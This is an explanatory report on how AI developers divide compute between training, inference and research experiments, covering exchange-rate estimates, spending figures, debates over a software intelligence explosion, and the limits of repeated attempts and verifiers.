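*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives an early estimate based on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 small networks to play it using AlphaZero, a method in which a program improves by playing against itself. Before each move, a tree search looks ahead through possible replies. Each position it examines takes another pass through the network, so the size of the search sets the inference compute. Jones trained every network with searches of 64 positions, then had saved versions play with searches of 1 to 512 positions.

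On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let Jones cut the search about fifteenfold without weakening the play. This makes c about 1.18, the base-10 logarithm of 15. The trade ended once the search had shrunk to a single position, because inference could be cut no further. Jones had thought of inference as using much less compute than training and was surprised that they traded so evenly. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

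Small-board Hex is a narrow test, since a network can learn almost perfect play on a 9 × 9 board in about three hours on one graphics card. Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the experiment in 2023 and found that the amount of search that extra training could replace depended on how good the players were. Among weak players, one order of magnitude more training compute replaced about 1.6 orders of magnitude of search compute. Among strong players, 1.6 orders of magnitude more training compute replaced only 1.1 orders of magnitude of search compute. Close to perfect play, training could no longer substitute for search, because even a larger network needed some search to get there.

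They also estimated how far other techniques let a developer trade one kind of compute for the other. The last column below is the inference figure divided by the training figure.

| Technique | Training (orders of magnitude) | Inference (orders of magnitude) | Average c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search in Hex, weak players | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Tree search in Hex, strong players | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
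| Training a smaller model on more text | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Repeated attempts, costly to check | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

Pruning means deleting a trained model's smallest weights and retraining the rest, usually over several rounds. Removing a fifth of the remaining weights each round until a tenth are left takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. The figures for pruning come from image models, and the figures for checking that takes little compute come only from programming and formal mathematics. Villalobos and Atkinson had no estimate for longer chains of reasoning.

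The marginal rate varies a lot around these averages. Villalobos and Atkinson's spans include every part of a trade in which that rate is better than six to one. If that limit is in orders of magnitude, like their other figures, the rate at a particular point could be anywhere between a sixth and six. Savings from different techniques can add up only if the techniques work in different ways, and they expected combining techniques to save two or three orders of magnitude at most.

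### The cheapest mix

In an analysis for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil used these estimates to work out how a developer should divide its compute. He started by asking why training a model took about as much compute as OpenAI used to generate tokens in a year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, which takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion.

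Suppose that c is 1 and that a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ operations) for training and 100 for inference. If it uses ten times as much compute for training, it needs only a tenth as much for inference to get the same performance. It then uses 10 zettaFLOP for each, or 20 in total instead of 101.

The same reasoning works for any exchange rate c. If the developer raises its training compute T by 1%, it uses another 0.01 × T and saves about 0.01 × c × I of its inference compute I. More training is worthwhile as long as the saving exceeds the added training compute, so the developer should stop when T = c × I.

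Erdil's formal proof supposes that β orders of magnitude of training trade for α of inference, so that c = α ÷ β. If the developer moves a distance t along the curve of equal performance, its total compute becomes

10^(−βt) × T + 10^(αt) × I.

If T and I are already the cheapest pair, this total must be at its minimum when t = 0. Setting the derivative to zero there gives αI = βT, and training's share of the total is therefore

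T ÷ (T + I) = α ÷ (α + β) = c ÷ (1 + c).

The developer should split its compute evenly if c = 1 and put two thirds into training if c = 2. Erdil checks the second case with a budget of 300 zettaFLOP. If the developer starts with 150 each for training and inference, it can increase training compute by 0.1 orders of magnitude, to about 189, and cut inference compute by 0.2 orders of magnitude, to about 95, without losing performance. The total falls to about 283, and the new split is almost exactly two to one. If the developer starts with 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same step raises the total to about 315, and a step of the same size in the other direction raises it to about 317.

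A moderately wrong split wastes little compute. When c is 1, spending three times as much on training as on inference takes about 15% more compute than an even split with the same performance. Spending ten times as much takes 74% more. At the average rates Villalobos and Atkinson found, training's best share is between 37% and 67%, so a developer that split its compute in half would lose little at any of these rates.

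In this rule, I is the compute for all the inference a model does, not for one answer. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that a single inference takes only about the square root of the training compute, as it roughly did for GPT-3. A laboratory with a few dozen hard problems to solve needs so little inference in total that it should use far more on each problem before it considers training a better model. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people should train more, so that each answer takes less compute.

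Extra demand is therefore a reason to train as well as to run more copies. If c is 1 and the number of tasks doubles, the cheapest response is to increase both training and inference by 41%, with each task using less inference than before. (This is one route to the increasing returns that Epoch AI expects from compute.)

Erdil's rule needs the exchange between training and inference compute to hold only for small changes around a developer's current position. It fails if the developer can no longer make that exchange, for example because it has already trained its model so heavily that more training would save no further inference. Inference could then take most of its compute. Erdil considered this the most plausible way for his conclusion to be wrong. He also didn't account for chips getting cheaper between training and use, or for developers not knowing in advance how much demand a model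 will meet.

### Rates for language models

Ord's rule of thumb in the Forethought paper is meant for language models. It counts an order of magnitude of inference as worth 0.7 of an order of magnitude of pre-training:

effective orders of magnitude = pre-training + 0.7 × inference.

One order of magnitude of training therefore replaces 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, orders of magnitude of inference, and the best share of compute for training is about 59%. Ord puts the plausible range for the weight at 0.5 to 1, which gives training shares of 67% to 50%. He takes that range from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, so it isn't independent evidence. He also warns against relying on such formulas, because the benefit of extra inference varies widely from task to task.

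Suppose a developer uses 59% of its compute for training and 41% for inference, then doubles its total compute while the number of tasks stays the same. According to the formula, doubling both uses gives the same gain as increasing training compute 3.2 times with no change in inference. The equivalent figure is 2.7 times if all the new compute goes into training, and 2.4 times if it all goes into inference. Splitting is best, but either one-sided choice still gives most of the gain.

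*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, provides more recent data. It compares published results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations used 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ used 1.6 million. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the actual ratio is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. That makes c about 1.16 and training's share about 54%.

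That is almost exactly Jones's figure for Hex, but the agreement is probably luck. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models into bands half an order of magnitude wide, so the difference in training compute could be from 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, which gives values of c from about 2.3 down to 0.8. Each band also mixes models from different companies and years, and outsiders can only estimate the training compute of most closed models.

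A token also takes more compute in a larger model. If the models trained with 10²⁵ operations had about three times as many weights as the weaker ones, as standard scaling implies, the weaker models would have used about 4.6 times as much compute as the stronger ones, rather than 14.4 times. That would make c about 0.7 and training's share about 40%.

Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of two open models avoids some of these problems. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as much as the smaller one's for the same proportional increase in tokens. Longer reasoning did little to make up for the smaller model's weaker training on that test, and only the larger model gained much from extra inference. On tau2-bench, which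 tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more, so a single exchange rate between training and inference compute can't describe both results.

The rate also depends on the kind of training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare inference with reinforcement learning. He found that it typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference, which makes c about 0.5. Epoch AI agrees that adding inference is often more efficient for tasks a model can already do, but says the data are thin and that developers have probably made reinforcement learning much more efficient since the early reasoning models.

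Ord's two results together give an illustrative split. Scaling up reinforcement learning by an order of magnitude would help half as much as scaling up inference by the same factor, and as much as scaling up pre-training by 0.35 of an order of magnitude. If pre-training has a weight of 1, inference therefore has 0.7 and reinforcement learning 0.35. The mix that needs the least compute for a given performance divides it in proportion to these weights, so pre-training would get about 49% of the compute, inference 34% and reinforcement learning 17%.

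### Training a model for repeated attempts

A developer can save more compute by planning training and running together, because which model it should train depends on how many attempts it expects to make. Developers often start from the Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 model from Google DeepMind, which recommends about 20 tokens of training text for each weight. This rule gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, but it ignores the compute needed to run the model. A developer can instead overtrain, which means using the same training compute on a smaller model and more text. The smaller model does somewhat worse on each attempt but uses less compute.

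Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how far to take this when a developer plans to attempt each question k times. Their Train-to-Test scaling laws choose the number of weights N, the number of training tokens D and the number of attempts k together. One version predicts the model's error on a task as

L = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b + G ÷ k^g.

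The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training set were, and the next two terms shrink as N and D grow. Roberts and colleagues added the last term, which shrinks as the number of attempts, k, grows, and fit all the constants to measurements. The training budget limits 6ND, and the inference budget limits 2Nk for each token. Halving N therefore lets the developer double both the training text and the number of attempts. At the best N, shrinking the model further would increase the error by at least as much as the extra text and attempts would reduce it.

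A second version predicts pass@k directly and has to allow for some questions being harder than others. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt on half the questions and no chance on the rest, for an average of 10%. If every question had that 10% chance, the model would solve about 65% of them within ten attempts. It will actually solve about 45%, because more attempts don't help with the questions it has no chance of solving.

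Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 model checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million weights. They trained 21 of these themselves because the existing set had no models as heavily overtrained as the formulas recommended. Both versions recommended much smaller models, trained on much more text, than the Chinchilla rule does.

The trained models supported this on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model had 37 million weights and a pass@k of 49.9%, against 27.3% for a Chinchilla-style model with 455 million weights and the same training and inference budgets. By the usual formulas, the small model trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per weight, and could make 27 attempts at each question, while the larger one trained on about 9 billion tokens and could make two. The advantage remained after further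 training on three of the tasks, although the recommended amount of overtraining fell slightly.

All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than frontier models. Roberts and colleagues extend their forecasts to 10²⁵ training operations, about 400,000 times the largest training run they used to fit them. The tasks were simple enough for very small models, but some success rates were still tiny. On one set of basic science questions, the overtrained model scored 0.14% and the larger one 0.07%. The measure also counts a question as solved even if nobody could tell which of the 27 guesses was right.

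Roberts and colleagues also take the two budgets as given, so their work doesn't test whether Erdil's split is correct. It does show that a developer shouldn't train the best possible model first and only then decide how many copies or attempts to run. Developers already seem to plan for heavy use. Google trained its 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 on 8 trillion tokens, nearly 900 per weight, and Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the Chinchilla recommendation.

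### What developers spend

Erdil predicted that neither use would outweigh the other by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI's spending in 2024 is a rough test of this. Epoch AI counts about $5 billion for training and research compute ($3 billion for training and about $2 billion for research), compared with $1.8 billion for inference. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so the last quarter is a projection. They probably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

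Where's Your Ed At published OpenAI's audited figures for 2025 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on R&D, a category that normally includes salaries. Of this, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, presumably mostly for compute. The cost of revenue, which is largely inference, was $7.5 billion. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, puts inference at $8.4 billion.

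Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for R&D, taken from press reports, and $2.7 billion for inference, calculated from the company's reported profit margin. The $6.8 billion total is close to the $7.3 billion that the Wall Street Journal found in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The prospectus also covers the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the prospectus to estimate the split between R&D and inference, counting free use of Claude as inference. Epoch AI also has figures for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their prospectuses.

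| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.6 billion (Microsoft only) | $7.5 billion | 59% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.2 billion | at most $1.1 billion | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% |
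| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Every developer except Z.ai is within Erdil's factor of ten, and OpenAI and Anthropic are within a factor of three. The prediction is loose, though, since any value of c between 0.1 and 10 would satisfy it. OpenAI moved towards inference and Anthropic towards R&D, so the two large developers don't seem to be settling on a common ratio. Z.ai had few customers relative to its research, and may have been training for sales it hoped to make later.

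The T in the formula covers only final training runs, not all R&D, and those runs used less than half of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. How much of the rest belongs in the comparison depends on whether it grows with the final run. If research always uses a fixed multiple of the final run's compute, the developer should set total R&D compute equal to c × I. If the developer would do the same research whatever the size of the final run, only the final run counts. OpenAI's ratio of training to inference in 2024 would be 2.8 in the first case and less than 1.4 in the second. Anthropic's R&D figure also includes the company's own use of Claude, which is inference.

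It would also be fairer to compare one year's R&D compute with the next year's inference, because a developer trains a model before selling it and has many more chips by the time customers use it. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $7.5 billion on inference in 2025, which puts the R&D share at 40% instead of 74%. Doubling Anthropic's inference figure for the first half of 2026 gives $4.8 billion to $6 billion for the year, compared with $4.1 billion of R&D compute in 2025, for an R&D share of 40% to 46%. The R&D share at these companies is therefore somewhat above or below half, depending on the years compared.

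Anthropic's recent choices are harder to fit to the rule. The company said that customers wanted more compute than it had, and Tom's Hardware calculates that it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve its models. Moving chips from research to customers would have earned an immediate profit, yet about two thirds of its compute spending went to R&D. Anthropic evidently expected that research to be worth more than the lost sales. We can't use Erdil's rule to judge whether Anthropic was right, because the rule treats training compute as spent on a single model and leaves out what a developer learns from its experiments about building the next one.

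## The case that experiments are the limit

AI companies also use compute for experiments, which show them how to build the next model. Before a developer commits its chips to a long training run, its researchers test changes to the model's design, training data and learning algorithm in smaller runs, and keep those that help. If copies take over the researchers' work, they will need experiments too. Those experiments run on the same chips as the copies, so a developer that ran too many copies would not have enough chips left to test all their ideas.

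Experiments link running more copies to training better models. Copies can suggest improvements to training, but someone has to test each improvement before it goes into a training run. Those that pass let the run get more out of the same compute.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, sets out the sceptics' argument before disputing it. Nobody can tell which changes will work in a large model without testing them. Copies can make experiments less wasteful, but beyond that the number of chips limits how many experiments can run. Good ideas also get harder to find, so each one takes more experiments than the last. With a fixed number of chips, research would eventually slow down however many copies worked on it.

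### How far copies can replace experiments

The formal version treats research like any other kind of production. Let L be the amount of researchers' work, whether people or copies do it, and E the compute available for experiments. Both equal 1 today. If the two count equally, the pace of research is

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers and experiments can replace each other. They are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits what the other can contribute.

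At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes R = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/E). With a hundred times the copies and no more experiments, R is 2 ÷ 1.01, or about 1.98. Unlimited copies could at most double the pace. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E, so a hundred times the copies give ten times the pace, and there is no ceiling.

| σ | 10 times the copies | 100 times | 10,000 times | Ceiling |
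|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

The table holds experiments constant, but copies and experiments both need chips. Suppose copies do all the research and a developer divides its research chips equally between copies and experiments. If it doubles its research chips and gives all the new ones to copies, the number of copies triples and experiments stay the same. The pace of research rises to 1.5 times its original level at σ = 0.5 and 1.7 times at σ = 1. Splitting the new chips equally would double both copies and experiments, which would double the pace at any σ.

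Much of the literature asks whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips, in what it calls a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the growth of algorithm quality A as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R^λ.

Here θ is a constant, φ measures how past progress affects the next discovery, and λ accounts for losses when many researchers work at once. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, which improve the algorithms further.

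If σ is above 1, this loop becomes explosive when φ + λ > 1, which earlier research found possible. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of compute in research, so the copies' contribution counts for less. If σ is below 1, the extra copies reach the ceiling, and the loop can explode only if φ exceeds 1. Progress would then explode even with a fixed team of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu think is implausible.

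### Estimates from AI companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu also made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should buy much more of it per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to wages. σ is the slope of compute per employee against the ratio of wages to compute prices, with both on logarithmic scales. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and assumed that AI did none of the research in that period.

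Their first specification measures experiments in raw compute and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. The second assumes that useful experiments must keep pace with the size of the largest models, so it divides research compute by training compute to measure how many near-frontier experiments a company could run. This gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

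The two answers differ because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute falls tenfold and the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, an experiment at 1% of the largest run's size costs ten times as much as before. Companies were spending a growing share of their research money on compute. In the first specification, they were moving towards the cheaper input, as one would expect with substitutes. In the second, they were spending more on an input whose price had risen faster than wages, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

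| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and the first estimate is above it, so the first result depends on how they price compute. They also note that if the first specification was right, adding training compute to it shouldn't have changed its estimate of σ, but the estimate did change.

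For the second result, Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. Neither result gives a developer much reason to prefer one value of σ to another.

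Even a middle value of σ would matter a great deal. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate the returns to AI research, r, where doubling the inputs multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. An r above 1 would let the loop accelerate. Their estimate is just under 1 when they use data on OpenAI's staff and compute, and higher when they use numbers of published papers. But if σ is 1 and compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, adding researchers alone has only a third of the effect, and all their central estimates fall below 1. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers.

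### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid having to choose a value of σ. They ask how much more research effort a company gets when its models improve by a given amount. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Progress would keep accelerating on fixed inputs if

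return to research × rise in effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1.

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5 index points per unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. Each further point must then raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

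Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown any gain from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point, though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

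They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening. The margin is thin. They also cite a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year once all stages of development count. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%. Faster growth in inputs would raise it again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. (The share must have been below 1% at the start.)

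Their model also gives a rough estimate of how much research spending would have to go to copies for better models to meet the 15% threshold. Older estimates of the trade between training and inference imply that one more index point is worth about 15–30% more copies. The gain in total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the copies' share of research spending. Copies would therefore have to account for about half of all research spending at 30%, and practically all of it at 15%. The rest would have to cover experiments, salaries and training data.

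Copies may also run out of good ideas while chips are still available. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a project to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that each model could spend up to $10,000 and started from code that people had already improved many times. Each 1% gain in speed took human contributors about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, a figure METR calls very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars.

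The agents' budget covered experiments as well as inference, so a shortage of experiments can't easily explain why they stalled. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low branches. Once it has cleared those, more robots of the same height wouldn't help. On this evidence, a developer would gain more from a better model than from more copies or experiments, although the evidence comes from a single, heavily optimised task, NanoGPT.

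Two members of the team are more cautious in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), where they write that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Replies from Forethought

Epoch AI pointed to an estimated σ of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, unlimited copies would speed up research only about fivefold. In his reply, Davidson accepts that compute could eventually limit research but expects the limit to come late.

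Davidson gives several reasons to distrust such estimates. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. Estimates of σ over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around the input they have most of. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

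The formula itself looks doubtful over such a range. It treats the two inputs alike, so at σ = 0.5 unlimited chips would also at most double the pace of a fixed group of researchers. Few people in the field would accept that, because training runs have grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010.

Some of Davidson's other replies depend on better weights, and others only on more copies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a model that leaves out experiments. In that model, efficiency gains produce more research per unit of compute, much as extra copies would, while capability gains reduce the share of research tasks that only people can do.

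**Better researchers choose better experiments.** This reply depends on training better models. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. A sixfold gain would exceed the ceiling of two at σ = 0.5, because a better researcher gets more out of each experiment. More copies of a median researcher would add work without improving anyone's judgement. The survey is small and the figure is a guess, but models' judgement seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

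**Small experiments may be enough.** Researchers could test ideas in runs that use a tiny fraction of the company's compute and extrapolate the results to full-size runs. More copies would then be useful for designing and analysing thousands of small runs. Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

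More recent evidence weakens this reply. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that many algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones. As an extreme case, they consider a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it further has no effect until the developer trains with more compute. Small experiments might miss such improvements entirely. However, developers may have found so many improvements of this kind because they expected compute to keep growing. If the supply were fixed, they might look for algorithms that work at small scale.

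**Efficiency gains let the same chips do more.** If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train and run a model of given ability, the same chips can support twice as many experiments and twice as many copies. L and E both double, so the pace doubles at any σ. The copies don't need to become more capable for this to work, as long as they can find these efficiency gains. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that such feedback could outpace diminishing returns.

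Whether efficiency gains ease the limit on experiments depends on what counts as an experiment. They let a company run more experiments at a fixed level of capability. But in Whitfill and Wu's second specification, they don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because they also make the largest training runs more effective by the same factor. The efficiency reply therefore works only if the small-experiments reply is at least partly true.

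Davidson also mentions gains that don't depend on new ideas, such as optimising all of a company's software and stopping unpromising experiments early. Copies of an existing model can do some of this work, especially where a test can confirm that a program runs faster. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent built on language models, found improvements that cut training time by 1%.

He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling at 32 times today's pace or higher. He bases much of this estimate on his judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could add five orders of magnitude to effective training compute in less than a year.

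### What AI companies have measured

Companies report large increases in researchers' output and smaller ones in the pace of research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) says that, according to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, AI had made the company's research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. A gain of less than twofold over 16 index points would be below 4.4% a point, well short of Cunningham and colleagues' threshold.

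If AI had really made researchers four times as productive, the formula would predict 1.6 times the pace at σ = 0.5 and twice the pace at σ = 1. Anthropic's figure would then favour a σ below 1. But the real gain may be smaller. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that staff surveys of this kind are hard to calibrate. Delays could also have causes other than experiments. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company expects compute to be the only limit if AI fully takes over its own development.

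OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. The increase coincided with heavier use of coding agents, but OpenAI's compute also grew a great deal, so the increase doesn't show that agents can get more experiments out of the same chips. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output, which suggests that people still chose most of the experiments. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

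An interruption that month hints at how scarce chips already are. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure systems, and over the following week the chips used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%. Researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by increasing similar work on other models. They evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on, though the replacements may have been less valuable than the experiments they put off.

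## How much more thinking on one problem buys

Views on how to divide compute differ first over how much a developer gains by using more of it on one hard problem without changing the model's weights. If extra attempts or longer reasoning could solve most of the problems a better model would, the developer could put off training one.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

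pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 63% of the time. At 0.01% per attempt, that falls to 1%, and the model needs 10,000 attempts to reach 63%. When the chance per attempt, p, is small, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) is close to 1 − e^(−pk), which depends only on p multiplied by k. Training that raises p from 0.01% to 1% therefore raises pass@k about as much as making 100 times as many attempts.

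Whether making more attempts or training a better model takes less compute depends on how many problems there are. If an attempt takes 50,000 tokens, 10,000 attempts take 500 million. The compute for a training run on 30 trillion tokens could instead generate 90 trillion, enough for 10,000 attempts at each of 180,000 problems. A training run that raised the chance that an attempt succeeds a hundredfold would therefore save compute only if the developer had at least about 180,000 problems to solve.

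The problems in a real collection vary in difficulty. For example, a model might succeed half the time on 40 out of 100 problems, one time in 100 on another 30, one time in 10,000 on another 20, and never on the last 10.

| Attempts at each problem | Problems solved, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 43 |
| 100 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 72 |
| 10,000 | 83 |
| 100,000 | 90 |
| 1,000,000 | 90 |

Each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve harder problems, so the number solved rises fairly steadily until it levels off at 90. Someone who stopped at 10,000 attempts would see little sign of this limit. No number of attempts solves the last ten problems, which need different weights or new information.

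*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that repeated attempts raised the success rates of some models of the time, but not all. With one attempt at each problem, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software faults in the SWE-bench Lite test set. With 250 attempts it fixed 56%, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system. On competitive programming problems, 10,000 attempts raised the small model Gemma-2B's success rate from 0.02% to 7.1%. But the Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved none of those problems in 10,000 attempts.

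On a logarithmic scale, the curves for better models in the same family had roughly the same shape but were shifted sideways. Using a better model therefore had about the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by a constant, as the formula predicts for small p. This gain didn't always make up for the extra compute a larger model uses per attempt. With the same inference compute, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 solved more problems than the 70-billion-weight version on three of four test sets. On competitive programming, the larger model nearly always did better.

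### Finding the right answer

Repeated attempts also need a verifier, and most verifiers are less reliable than a proof checker. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. In the competitive programming set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that were supposed to be correct.

Wrongly accepting a bad answer does most damage on hard problems. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

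p ÷ (p + f × (1 − p)).

Suppose f, the share of incorrect answers that pass the check, is 1%. If the model succeeds on 1% of its attempts, about half of the answers that pass are correct. If it succeeds on 0.01%, only about 1% of them are. More attempts don't improve this share, because they add correct and incorrect answers in the same proportion.

Where no verifier exists, a developer can use majority voting, which means taking the model's most common answer. This works if the right answer is the one the model gives most often. Suppose the right answer comes up in 30% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 40%. A single attempt is right 30% of the time, but a vote among a thousand attempts will almost always pick the wrong answer. The ceiling for majority voting is therefore the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right.

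Brown and colleagues measured how low that ceiling can be. On MATH, a set of maths word problems, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when they tried to pick out the correct answers by majority voting or with a second model trained to score them, the best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

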